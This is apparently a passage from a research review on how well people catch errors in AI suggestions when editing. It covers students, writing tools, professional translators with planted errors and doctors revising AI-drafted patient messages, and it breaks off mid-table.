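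The students first spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1, a language model, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. On the researchers' instructions, four were sound and four contained errors. Of the flawed suggestions, one cited an invented or misapplied theory, another recommended irrelevant data, a third drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and a fourth proposed a structure that did not suit the assignment. The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended.

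In the main comparison, 65 students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason for each decision. Because this requirement applied to both accepting and rejecting, it did not make either one easier, but it did remove the advantage that accepting has in many writing tools.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
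| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who gave reasons rejected many more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. The catch rate (the share of flawed suggestions rejected) rose from 35% to 59%, while the false alarm rate went from 19% to 14%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. By contrast, the correction requirement in the emissions experiment mainly changed how readily people objected.

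The results may differ because people in the emissions experiment could avoid the extra work of objecting by agreeing, while the students had to write something whatever they decided. Thinking of a reason could lead the students to read the suggestion more closely. But the two experiments also had different tasks and participants. A direct test would give the same people the same errors and vary whether they had to give reasons for accepting, for rejecting or for both.

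Having students decide on each suggestion separately seems to have had little effect on its own. In a third group, students could choose at the start to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. In this group, 32% accepted all eight, almost the same share as in the group that had to decide on each suggestion. A software fault stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so this group's results can't show whether separate decisions helped students reject particular flaws.

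Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median decision time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. The request for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad, although general suspicion should have made students reject more sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, and the study covered a single ungraded activity in one course.

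The reasons were often weak. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits the AI had described. Some gave the same short reason for several decisions.

Some students rejected a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the invented or misapplied theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 objected solely because the theory did not fit or support their argument. Both groups count as successful rejections in the experiment, but a student in the second group might accept an invented theory that supported her case. The students who spotted the problem had tried to verify the source, knew enough about learning theories to be doubtful, or were unsure and wanted to check before accepting the suggestion.

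A person can therefore give a reason without making the decisive check. The employee with the water report could accept 4.8 and write "seems plausible". If the tool instead asked her to enter the matching figure from the source table before she accepted or rejected the AI's figure, she would have to find 4.3. Accepting would then take as much work as rejecting. Neither experiment tested this design, and it would be practical only for claims with a source she can look up.

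## Accepting AI edits one at a time in a document

Many writing tools divide an AI's revision into separate changes and let the writer accept or reject each one. Most research on these tools studies co-writing, in which a person and a language model produce a text together. Researchers usually measure the quality of the text, the number of edits, how satisfied people are with the result and how much they feel it is their own. They seldom count how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

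### How the size of a suggestion affects the writer

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) asked 131 people to write three short argumentative texts. They wrote one without AI. For the other two, they could press a key to get five suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. Each suggestion was a sentence in one text and a paragraph in the other. People could ignore the suggestions, or insert one and edit it as they liked. They therefore had the same editing control in both texts, but had less to review at a time when the suggestions were sentences.

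| Change compared with writing without AI | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text (scale of 1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction (scale of 1 to 20) | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Feeling of ownership (scale of 1 to 20) | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| Number of edits | −334 | −795 |
| Spelling errors | No clear change | No clear change |

Sentence suggestions preserved more of the writers' feeling of ownership than paragraph suggestions did, but led to worse texts. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that sentence suggestions disrupted people's thinking by making them switch between composing and judging single sentences, while a paragraph gave them a structure to work from. If small decisions disrupt reviewers in the same way, someone who works through twenty separate changes may find it harder to follow the document's overall argument.

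The edit counts are weak evidence of checking. People made roughly 2,400 edits per text even when they had no AI output to correct, apparently because the log counted ordinary typing. The only errors Dhillon and colleagues counted were spelling errors in the finished text, so a false claim that a writer accepted would not have been counted.

Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022), in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, compared two ways of writing with AI on a smartphone. Their 18 participants wrote birthday greetings and holiday stories, with and without AI. In one design, GPT-2 added a word every second until the person stopped it to edit the text. In the other, it offered three phrases to choose from.

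Participants pressed backspace 188 times per text with the continuous design, compared with 40 when choosing phrases and 46 without AI. Yet they felt least like the author of the continuous text, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the chosen phrases and 5 for text they wrote alone. Satisfaction followed the same order.

People made the most corrections in the design they liked least, so signs of engagement can conflict. They were deleting text, often in long runs, because it had strayed from what they wanted to write, so much of this correcting had little to do with errors. A birthday greeting has no source table to check it against, and Lehmann and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught a mistake.

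### Asking for more than a click

*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes two interfaces that cannot finish a text without the writer's continuing involvement. In one, the writer asks for a revision but has to build the AI's answer herself, by typing or by tapping short suggested phrases. In the other, the editor highlights words she might want to change and hints at an alternative when she points at a highlighted word, but she makes the change herself.

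They describe the aim with an amplification ratio, which divides the entropy (the amount of information) of the system's output by that of the user's input. A click on "accept" or "reject" carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes/no question, but it can add a hundred words to a document, so the ratio is high. Building the same text phrase by phrase lowers the ratio.

People may not check the content even when the ratio is low. The employee with the water report could tap 4.8 in a list of suggested figures without opening the source table. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people can still accept suggestions quickly, and they have tried their designs only informally. Having to write a reason for each decision, which helped the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment, also adds work, but it directs that work toward judging whether the suggestion is sound.

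*TreeWriter* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that gives writers control over parts of a long document. It stores the document as a tree, with outlines in the upper nodes and finished text mostly in the lower ones. When the AI proposes a change to a node, the editor shows the old text beside a version with the changes marked. The writer can edit the proposal before accepting it.

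Twelve students used both TreeWriter and Google Docs with the Gemini assistant to revise a 4,000-word article and write a short essay. They rated their control over edits at 5.0 out of 7 with TreeWriter and 3.75 with Google Docs. One said the marked changes made editing faster and easier. But many said they often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely, even though TreeWriter prompted them to confirm each change. With both tools, the students tended to search for the relevant section and then leave most of the editing to the AI.

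One participant noticed that TreeWriter had turned a point about plagiarism into one about cheating. Zhang and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows how many similar changes the others missed. The two tools also differed in many other ways, which makes the ratings weak evidence about node-level control. Still, the students' accounts show that people can value control over each change but make little use of it.

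### Teaching assistants who could change everything

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter, a tool with extensive editing control, in a university economics course. The 354 students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments from one of 11 teaching assistants. Each teaching assistant used FeedbackWriter for one essay and worked without AI for the other.

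FeedbackWriter worked through a rubric, a list of about 35 points that each essay should cover. For each point, the AI marked the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had covered the point and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could reverse the judgment and insert, edit or ignore the comment. The box for the final comment started empty, so the teaching assistant had to fill it to send a comment, but the AI's judgments stood unless someone changed them.

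Students who received AI-assisted comments wrote revisions that scored 0.50 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. These students did no better on a later test of what they had learned, and the teaching assistants spent about as long on each essay as they did without AI. An AI scored the revisions using the same rubric procedure that helped produce the comments, which could have favoured the AI-assisted group. An expert who checked 2,100 of the AI's rubric judgments agreed with 84.6% of them.

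The teaching assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgments, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its errors they caught. If the AI was wrong about 15% of the time, as the expert's check suggests, they would have missed about a quarter of its errors even if every change they made was right. That estimate is rough because the expert read only 60 essays and some rubric points leave room for disagreement.

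The number of changed judgments also fell, from 4.7 per first draft on the first essay to 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which made the AI more accurate. But a different group of teaching assistants used the tool for the second essay, and less careful checking would also have lowered the number. A few planted errors could have distinguished these explanations.

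The teaching assistants used their editing control to improve comments. They changed 806 after inserting them, for example by adding a hint or pointing to a particular passage. They repositioned the AI's highlights only 11 times, because moving them would not have changed what students saw. They also said the AI pointed out mistakes they would have overlooked. The students may therefore have benefited mainly from additional comments, whether or not the teaching assistants caught the AI's errors. Measuring the value of editing control would have required another group of teaching assistants who could only approve or refuse the same comments.

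### How InkSync divided a revision into edits

An earlier project comes closer to measuring error detection. For *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built InkSync, an editor that showed an AI's suggestions as separate edits inside the document. InkSync used GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so its error rate is a poor guide to how often today's AI makes mistakes. But the researchers also deliberately had it suggest false edits and counted how many of those edits people let through.

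Accepting AI edits one at a time is meant to solve a problem with chatbots, which often answer a request for edits with a complete new draft. The writer then has to find out what changed. In a survey of 64 professional workers, 17% said they copied the whole new version into their document.

InkSync had the AI return each edit as a record containing a passage from the draft, its replacement and a label showing whether the replacement added new information. The program discarded the edit if it could not find an exact match for the passage in the draft. Otherwise, it compared the two versions word by word, coloured the insertions and deletions, and offered buttons to accept or dismiss the edit. In the water report, one record might contain the sentence with last year's household consumption, the same sentence with 4.8 million, and a label marking the figure as new.

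The researchers told the AI to prefer small edits, with enough surrounding words to make each one understandable, because they reasoned that smaller pieces give the writer more precise control. However, when the AI answered a request with several edits, the writer could also accept them all with one click instead of deciding on each one.

InkSync had three features for dealing with false information, called Warn, Verify and Audit. Warn told the writer when an edit contained new, unverified information. The AI only had to judge whether the information was new, which is easier than judging whether it is true. When the researchers labelled 200 edits themselves, they agreed with the AI on 97.5%. Because Warn did not check whether new information was true, it appeared on correct new figures as well as wrong ones.

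When the writer clicked Verify, the AI suggested web searches, and clicking on one opened the results in a new browser tab. She had to read the results and reach her own conclusion. She could then label the information as verified, incorrect or uncertain before deciding whether to accept it.

Once a writer accepts an AI edit, it usually looks like the rest of the document, and she may forget where it came from. One participant who used TreeWriter for collaborative writing had similar trouble telling AI text from colleagues' text. InkSync tracked the origin of each character, even through further editing, and highlighted the AI's remaining text in a read-only view so that the writer or someone else could audit it after the editing. Some tools for translators highlight words that are likely to be wrong, but InkSync's colours showed only where the text came from, whether it added information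 and how an auditor had labelled it.

### How many false edits people accepted

In the experiment with false edits, 35 people customised emails for a fictional travel agency by adding suggestions suited to a particular customer and destination. The researchers chose Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia because the participants, who worked in the United States, were unlikely to know them well. The AI alternately received normal instructions and instructions to introduce subtle factual errors, such as a mistake about where a dish comes from.

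Each person edited one email with separate edits but no help with checking, and another with Warn and Verify. They had about five minutes for each.

| Average per person | Separate edits only | With Warn and Verify |
|---|---|---|
| True edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| False edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started with Verify | 0 | 2.1 |
| False edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of false edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

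People could dismiss any edit with a click, but without help they let in more than three quarters of the false ones. Warnings and suggested searches nearly doubled the share of false edits that people kept out, but more than half still reached the email.

People used Verify for only about a third of the edits they received. An average check took 44 seconds, so checking all six edits would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes they had. A professional with more time might check more, but would still have to choose which edits to check in a long document with hundreds of them.

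With verification, the number of inaccurate edits people accepted fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or by about a quarter. In their introduction, Laban and colleagues put the reduction at 44%. That figure matches the share of false edits that people kept out when they had help (43.5%), which does not measure the change from having no help.

In a final task, each participant had five minutes to audit an email from one of the earlier tasks. When writers had used Warn and Verify, they and the auditors together kept out or identified 73% of the false edits. The paper claims that its methods helped people detect and avoid three times as many errors because 73% is about three times 23.4%. This claim compares having all three features with having none, and it counts an error as soon as an auditor marks it as incorrect, even though someone still has to correct it.

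The audit seems to have been about as useful as the checking during editing. Writers with Warn and Verify let through 56.5% of the false edits, and auditors had to identify about half of those to raise the total caught to 73%. This is approximate because the researchers selected emails with at least five AI edits for the audit. Auditors also had the advantage of seeing all the AI's text highlighted, and they only had to check the email, while writers also had to make it good. The experiment cannot show which of these differences helped more.

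The results for Warn and Verify have two further weaknesses. Laban and colleagues did not report how many true edits people rejected, so we can't tell whether the warnings made people better at spotting false edits or only more likely to reject any edit. The share of false edits that people kept out is also an imperfect measure of how many they caught, because it includes edits they dismissed for other reasons, such as clumsy wording.

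The order of the tasks could also explain some of the improvement. The paper lists editing without help as the first task and editing with help as the second, and it does not mention varying the order. Laban and colleagues say they randomised the order in their earlier study with InkSync. If everyone worked without help first, they had practised the task and perhaps noticed some false suggestions before the warnings appeared. They might have rejected more false edits even without the warnings. Having half of the participants start with the warnings would have solved this problem.

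### Feeling in control of the edits

The earlier study also measured how much control people felt they had. The researchers analysed data from 52 people, each of whom edited travel emails with three of six interfaces. A useful comparison is between a chatbot that gave suggestions only in the chat, so people had to add them to the email by hand, and one that placed separate edits in the email.

| | Plain chat | Chat with separate edits |
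|---|---|---|
| "I felt in control of the editing process" (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Suggestions were easy to integrate (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Recommendations added per email | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Major factual errors | 5 in 29 emails | 5 in 30 emails |
| Minor factual errors | 6 in 29 emails | 15 in 30 emails |

People rated their control at 4.3 both with separate AI edits and when editing without AI. They rated it 4.1 with an interface that combined all four of InkSync's ways of suggesting edits. The standard errors were 0.1 to 0.2, so differences this small could be due to chance. The difference in how easily people could integrate suggestions was much larger.

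Separate edits did not reduce the number of major errors. They may have made it easier to add minor ones, although people also included more recommendations and so had more opportunities to be wrong. Buttons for individual edits make it easier to add a false statement as well as to reject one. The researchers checked only the errors that GPT-4 found, so both interfaces may have produced others that nobody noticed. The counts are small, but they fit the later experiment's results.

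The comparison also did not show that entering text by hand protects people from errors. InkSync blocked people from pasting more than 50 characters at a time, so those using plain chat had to retype longer suggestions or copy them in pieces. They still introduced about as many major errors. Someone can retype a false claim about Jordan without having any reason to doubt it.

### When polish hides a flaw

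Accepting good edits can also make an existing problem harder to see. Atlassian, a software company, tested this with 903 office workers who reviewed a proposal to reduce IT support requests by building a website where employees could find answers themselves. The proposal had two planted reasoning errors. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of the number of support requests.

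The researchers randomly assigned each person to read a rough draft, an AI-polished version, or the polished version labeled "Early Draft" with a request for feedback. The AI corrected grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language, but left both flaws in place.

Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing plan and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, but they spent 62% more time on their reviews.

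Atlassian suggests that rough edges signal to readers that a draft still needs careful review. The results with the label support this explanation, since adding it almost eliminated the effect of polish without changing the proposal. The share of reviewers who considered the polished draft highly finished fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers became as willing to criticise it as the rough draft. But the label came with a request for feedback, so either could have made the difference. Managers and people over 45 found the flaws about equally often in the rough and polished versions, which may mean that experience makes reviewers less susceptible to polish.

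These figures are hard to interpret because Atlassian reports relative changes, not how many people found each flaw. A 22% drop could mean a fall from 50% to 39%, or from 10% to about 8%. The company also gives no false alarm rate. Reviewers of the rough draft may have criticised more of everything, including the sound parts.

The reviewers in this experiment commented on a finished draft and did not edit it, but the result suggests a risk for people who do edit. If the author of the proposal had accepted twenty improvements to its wording, one at a time, each decision might have been right, but the document's main flaws would still have become harder for the next reader to notice.

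### Flaws that no single edit contains

Rejecting an edit can remove an error, such as the figure of 4.8 million, but it can't add the plan missing from Atlassian's proposal. Rejecting all the polishing edits would only restore a rougher proposal that still lacks the plan.

The wrong measure of success appears in the text, but counting visits to a website seems reasonable on its own. A reader can see the flaw only by comparing the measure with the proposal's purpose, which may be stated several pages away. A reviewer who looks at one edit at a time, with a few surrounding words, has little reason to make that comparison.

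Several correct edits can even combine into an error. Suppose the water report's source table now counts student residences as households. The AI updates the consumption figure correctly but leaves a sentence saying that households have become more wasteful. Every figure matches its source, but the conclusion compares two different groups of people. Rejecting the new figure would only bring back an outdated one. The sentence that needs to change may not appear among the edits, because the AI didn't change it.

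Free editing lets the reviewer repair such flaws once she finds them, but a list of changes may direct her attention elsewhere. Arnold and Kim found that their designs helped with trimming and clarifying sentences but not with larger revisions, because the designs focused attention on local choices. InkSync's audit has a similar limit, since it highlights only the AI's text. Laban and colleagues suggest that future versions check everything in a document, whoever wrote it.

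A rubric can prompt a reviewer to consider points that a draft leaves out. One rubric point in the economics course required students to recognise that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes. An essay that discussed only oat milk had no sentence about this for a teaching assistant to correct, but the point still appeared in FeedbackWriter's list. Someone reviewing Atlassian's proposal could use similar questions, such as how employees will learn about the site and whether the measure of success matches the goal. A rubric helps only with omissions that somebody has foreseen.

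The rubric also divided some problems too finely. When a student had misunderstood a central concept, the AI often produced a separate comment for each point that the misunderstanding affected. Some teaching assistants replaced these with a single comment about the concept, because the student needed to understand it before comments on the details could help. FeedbackWriter let them write whatever they wanted. If they had only been able to accept or reject each comment, they could have shortened the list but not explained what the problems had in common.

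## Professional translators correcting text with planted errors

Many professional translators now correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch, a job called post-editing. They see the source text beside the machine's version and can change any word. Experiments on post-editing mostly vary the guidance translators get. These experiments show how many errors skilled people miss with full editing control and the source in front of them, but they don't compare that control with accept/reject review.

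In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied a common kind of guidance, highlights on words that may be wrong. Like InkSync's warnings, or the highlights some tools put on doubtful code, these show the reviewer where to look and leave her to judge whether there is an error.

### How the highlights worked

The study involved 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them, 12 per language, corrected about 6,800 words of social media posts and summaries of biomedical papers. NLLB, an open translation model, had produced the drafts.

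The researchers first sorted the translators by speed, then randomly assigned them to four conditions, so that each condition had a fast, an average and a slow translator in each language. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights marking possible errors, which were words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when correcting the same texts beforehand. The researchers intended this condition to show how well highlights could work at their best.

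The other two groups saw automatic highlights. One kind marked words NLLB was uncertain about. The researchers measured this uncertainty by running the model ten times with parts of it randomly switched off and checking how much each word's probability varied. The other kind came from XCOMET, a separate error-detection model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors.

The researchers also planted the same 13 serious errors in both languages. For example, they removed the negation from a sentence reporting no significant differences between groups of patients. They also swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and replaced the name of one enzyme with another.

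### How many planted errors the translators changed

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| From other translators' edits | 65% | 63% |
| From the model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| From the error detector | 62% | 60% |

Translators with complete editing control and no highlights missed more than half of the planted errors. Those with highlights changed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the errors. Sarti and colleagues describe this as "16-20% more", which understates the relative increase of about 40%. Each condition had six translators, with 78 chances in total to catch an error. The group without highlights caught 34, and the groups with highlights caught 47 to 49 each. The published rates combine the two languages, so they don't show whether highlights helped Italian and Dutch translators equally.

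More than half of the additional catches with highlights involved three wrong acronyms in one document. Nobody working without highlights changed those acronyms. For the other ten errors, the catch rate was 57% without highlights and 65% to 70% with them.

The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error in both languages, but the translators who saw them left 40% of the errors in place. Only two of these six translators changed the sentence with the missing negation, compared with three of the six who had no highlights.

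Highlights may also have made people less careful with unmarked text. The error detector failed to mark three of the planted errors in either language. Translators who saw its highlights changed 36% of these, about the same as the 39% for translators without highlights. All six translators without highlights dealt with one of the three, an addition to the text, but only three of the six with the detector's highlights did. This would fit automation bias if people treated unmarked text as safe, but three errors are too few to establish it.

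The groups were so small that one or two unusually careful people could account for much of any difference between them. The highlights based on other translators' edits left one wrong acronym unmarked in both languages, yet translators who saw those highlights changed it 58% of the time, and nobody working without highlights changed it. A highlight on another wrong acronym in the same passage may have alerted the Dutch translators, or the group with these highlights may have checked more thoroughly.

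### Why edit counts were a poor guide

Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less. The table below compares the amount of editing with the errors that other professionals later found in a random sample of 148 passages. The counts are averages per translator.

| Language and highlights | Share of text edited | Major errors left | Minor errors left |
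|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, before editing | | 55 | 95 |
| Italian, none | 5% | 19 | 79 |
| Italian, other translators' edits | 12% | 6 | 38 |
| Italian, model's uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 77 |
| Italian, error detector | 16% | 28 | 71 |
| Dutch, before editing | | 39 | 95 |
| Dutch, none | 14% | 24 | 77 |
| Dutch, other translators' edits | 10% | 32 | 88 |
| Dutch, model's uncertainty | 11% | 18 | 66 |
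| Dutch, error detector | 9% | 30 | 104 |

The Italian translators who used the error detector edited three times as much text as those without highlights but left more major errors. In Dutch, translators with uncertainty highlights edited less than those without highlights and left fewer major errors. In both cases, the amount of editing was a misleading measure of care.

These counts also weaken the case for automatic highlights. Across both languages, translators left 43 major errors without highlights and 60 or 58 with automatic ones, even though highlights seemed to help with the planted errors. Sarti and colleagues argue that broad quality measures can miss a narrow benefit for critical errors. That may be right, but a translator's client would care about the other major errors too.

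To find out why editing changed, the researchers took the highlights based on other translators' edits and checked how much of the same text was edited by translators who had not seen them. In Italian, translators who saw the highlights edited 37% of the marked text and about 8% of the rest, compared with 18% and 3% for those who didn't. The highlights therefore seem to have made Italian translators more willing to edit both marked and unmarked text, which resembles a lower response threshold.

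Dutch translators edited about as much of the marked text with highlights (26%) as without (28%), but they edited only about 6% of the unmarked text, compared with 11% without highlights. They may have stopped making unnecessary changes there, or stopped checking it. An edit count can't distinguish these explanations because it combines real corrections, matters of taste and changes that make the text worse. Some changes did make the text worse. The Dutch group with the error detector finished with more minor errors than the machine translation had contained, largely because raters found more awkward phrasing.

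It is unclear why the two languages differed. Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, since the pattern was consistent within each language. But the difference could also have come from the groups without highlights, which had only three translators per language. The three Italians in those groups edited much less than the three Dutch translators, while the Italian and Dutch groups with highlights edited more similar amounts.

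Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Even the highlights based on other professionals' edits got little approval, and no kind of highlight consistently made people faster. If the higher catch rate for planted errors is real, translators benefited without noticing. In other studies, people have liked forms of control that did little for their accuracy, so reported satisfaction can overstate or understate the benefit.

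### Composing with the machine instead of correcting it

A translator can also stay involved by writing the translation herself while the machine suggests how to continue. In this method, called interactive translation, the system shows a complete suggestion and revises the rest of it whenever she types something different. Arnold and Kim propose a similar approach in which people write phrase by phrase.

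Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) compared this with post-editing in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*. They recruited 32 professional translators, half working from French to English and half from English to German. Each translator used both methods, on different sentences from software, medical texts and news. Other professionals then ranked the translations but did not count errors.

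| | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence, post-editing | 46.0 seconds | 51.8 seconds |
| Time per sentence, interactive | 54.6 seconds | 63.3 seconds |
| Effect of interactive mode on quality | Slightly better | No clear difference |

Interactive translation took roughly a fifth longer than post-editing. Interactive translations from French had about a 53% chance of winning a comparison, against 47% for post-edited ones. This is some evidence that composing improves the result, but the gain was small and appeared in only one language pair. All the translators knew post-editing and none had used the interactive mode before, so practice might have reduced the difference in speed.

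The researchers also measured how much each finished translation differed from the machine's first suggestion. Translations with more changes tended to be worse from French, where the suggestions were generally good, and better into German, where they were poor. The translators chose how much to edit, so this doesn't prove that editing caused the difference in quality. It suggests that the same number of edits can be a good sign with a weak draft and a bad sign with a strong one.

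### Better drafts leave harder errors

Machine translation improved sharply around 2016, when Google moved from statistical methods, which assembled translations from phrases, to neural networks, which produced more fluent text. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 experiment with the newer system to see how the change affected error correction. In both experiments, Japanese students corrected a translation of the same 486-word English text about Steve Jobs.

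| | Older system, 43 students | Neural system, 28 students |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort compared with translating from scratch | 75% | 79% |

With the better draft, students produced a better final text but caught a smaller share of the errors. They did not find the work significantly easier, even though they had fewer errors to fix. Yamada attributes this to the kind of error that remained. The older system left words untranslated and made obvious grammatical mistakes, while the neural system's errors resembled those the students made themselves, especially mistranslations.

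The neural system had already removed many errors that were easy to spot, so students would correct a lower percentage of the rest even if they were just as skilled and careful. The two passages that caused the most trouble with the neural system had also caused the most trouble with the older one. Yamada also describes the difference in correction rates as not significant, and both experiments used a single text.

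The students failed in different ways on those two passages. In one, the draft said that an executive had "moved to" the company NeXT, when the source said he had turned to it for a solution. The students edited this passage less than average and mostly overlooked the error. In the other, the draft said that Jobs "became a member" of the film *Toy Story*, which had credited him as an executive producer. Many students saw that something was wrong but replaced the phrase with another mistake, such as that he had invested money. An experimenter who counts detection would find an edit in the right place in the log and score these students as successful, but the finished translation would still misinform its reader.

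Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, found a similar gap between how much professionals edited and how much the text improved when they corrected GPT-4's translations of 460 English passages into German. The editors changed 68% of the passages. The share of error-free passages rose from 34% to 46%, but the number of major errors fell by only 4%. Editors who worked on a weaker system's translations reduced major errors by 41%, but their edited text still had more major errors than GPT-4's unedited translations.

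These are net changes, so new errors may have offset some corrections. The researchers found that editing improved some passages and made others worse. Because they planted no errors and raters can disagree about what counts as a major error, a 4% change is hard to distinguish from noise. But the result shows that people can edit two thirds of the passages in a good draft without removing many of its serious errors.

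The editors changed only 35% of the passages in a human translation, even though raters considered it worse than GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors stand out more in machine text because its patterns are less familiar than those of human writing, which would fit Yamada's explanation. However, major errors fell by only about 3% in the human translation and 4% in GPT-4's, so the additional editing of the machine text did little to reduce them. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an older language model, reduced major errors by 28% in the human translation but increased them by 9% in GPT-4's.

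Finding the remaining errors may require knowing the subject as well as the languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had language-processing researchers and a group of translators and linguists correct French translations of the same research summaries. The two groups differed significantly, particularly in fluency and the accuracy of their terminology.

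### New tools that measure speed and effort

Developers of newer translation tools have tried to make the AI's suggestions easier to inspect. In CHORUS, seven AI agents each suggest changes for one aspect of quality, such as accuracy, terminology or style. A chatbot may change all of these at once, so the translator has to work out what each change was meant to fix. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared CHORUS with a GPT-5.3 chatbot among 30 licensed translators working between English and Chinese. With CHORUS, the translators finished 34% faster and reported less mental effort, and their translations scored higher on two automatic measures of quality.

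These results are weak evidence of how many errors translators caught. Automatic measures score a translation by comparing it with a reference version or by predicting human ratings, and they can miss improvements made by editing. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, one such measure showed no improvement from editing the biomedical texts, although professional raters saw large improvements. CHORUS also differed from the chatbot in several ways, including a memory of each translator's earlier changes, so the separate suggestions may not explain the gain.

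In *TranslationCorrect*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested an editor that highlights likely errors and explains them when the user points at them. The 12 users found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than marking errors in a spreadsheet. The researchers did not count the errors users caught, so the lower effort could reflect better support or less checking.

### Editing a list of errors instead of the text

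A reviewer can also edit the machine's list of possible errors without changing the translation. She deletes wrong entries, adjusts others and adds entries for errors missing from the list. This separates judging a text from correcting it, as Beck and colleagues recommended for data checking.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied 18 professional translators reviewing translations in which errors had already been marked. To test whether the translators would trust the marks too much, the researchers added false ones, labelling as major errors words that three earlier reviewers had all considered correct. The translators deleted 82% of the false marks and kept 13% unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts. In English-to-German texts, they deleted 71% and kept 25% unchanged. A few translators kept most of the false marks that remained, including one who kept 79% of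 theirs, so an average over all reviewers can hide someone who accepts most false marks.

Translators also found many errors on a second look that had been missed on the first. When they returned to their own earlier marks, they added 30% to 41% more. When they started from a machine's list, they marked 1.7 to 2 new errors for every one already on it, so the list did not stop them searching. This may be because they only had to find errors, whereas a post-editor has to deliver a good translation and can easily spend her time on style.

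Starting from a machine's list also brought their marks closer to those of other careful reviewers. The researchers used this agreement as evidence of quality because nobody had a complete list of true errors. An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), used a system designed to mark too many errors rather than too few. The system cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds without lowering quality, and the researchers found little automation bias.

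Such marks help only if the reviewer can judge them. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share or needed a bilingual person's review. All the translations had planted errors, but half were still safe to share. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of help.

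| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlights on likely errors | 65% |
| An AI's explanation of the quality | 69% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 72% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 77% |

Highlights were the only kind of help that did not significantly improve decisions. Someone who doesn't read Spanish can't compare a highlighted word with the source, as a professional translator can, and has to trust the highlight. The questions gave participants two English answers to compare, which they could do without knowing Spanish. Participants rated the AI's explanations and the questions equally helpful, but they made fewer correct decisions with the explanations. In every group except the one with explanations, people were significantly better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones.

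## Doctors editing AI-drafted messages and summaries

Many clinics let patients write to their doctors through an online patient portal, and some now have a language model draft the replies. The doctor, who knows the subject and is responsible for the reply, can change anything in the draft before sending it under her own name. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The studies often measured how much text the doctors changed and how long the messages were, but neither measure shows whether a doctor removed an error.

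### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues counted the errors that doctors left in AI drafts, using a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, and that four of the drafts were faulty. The faults were objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

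| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Doctors who failed to fix a given faulty draft | 13 to 15 of 20 |
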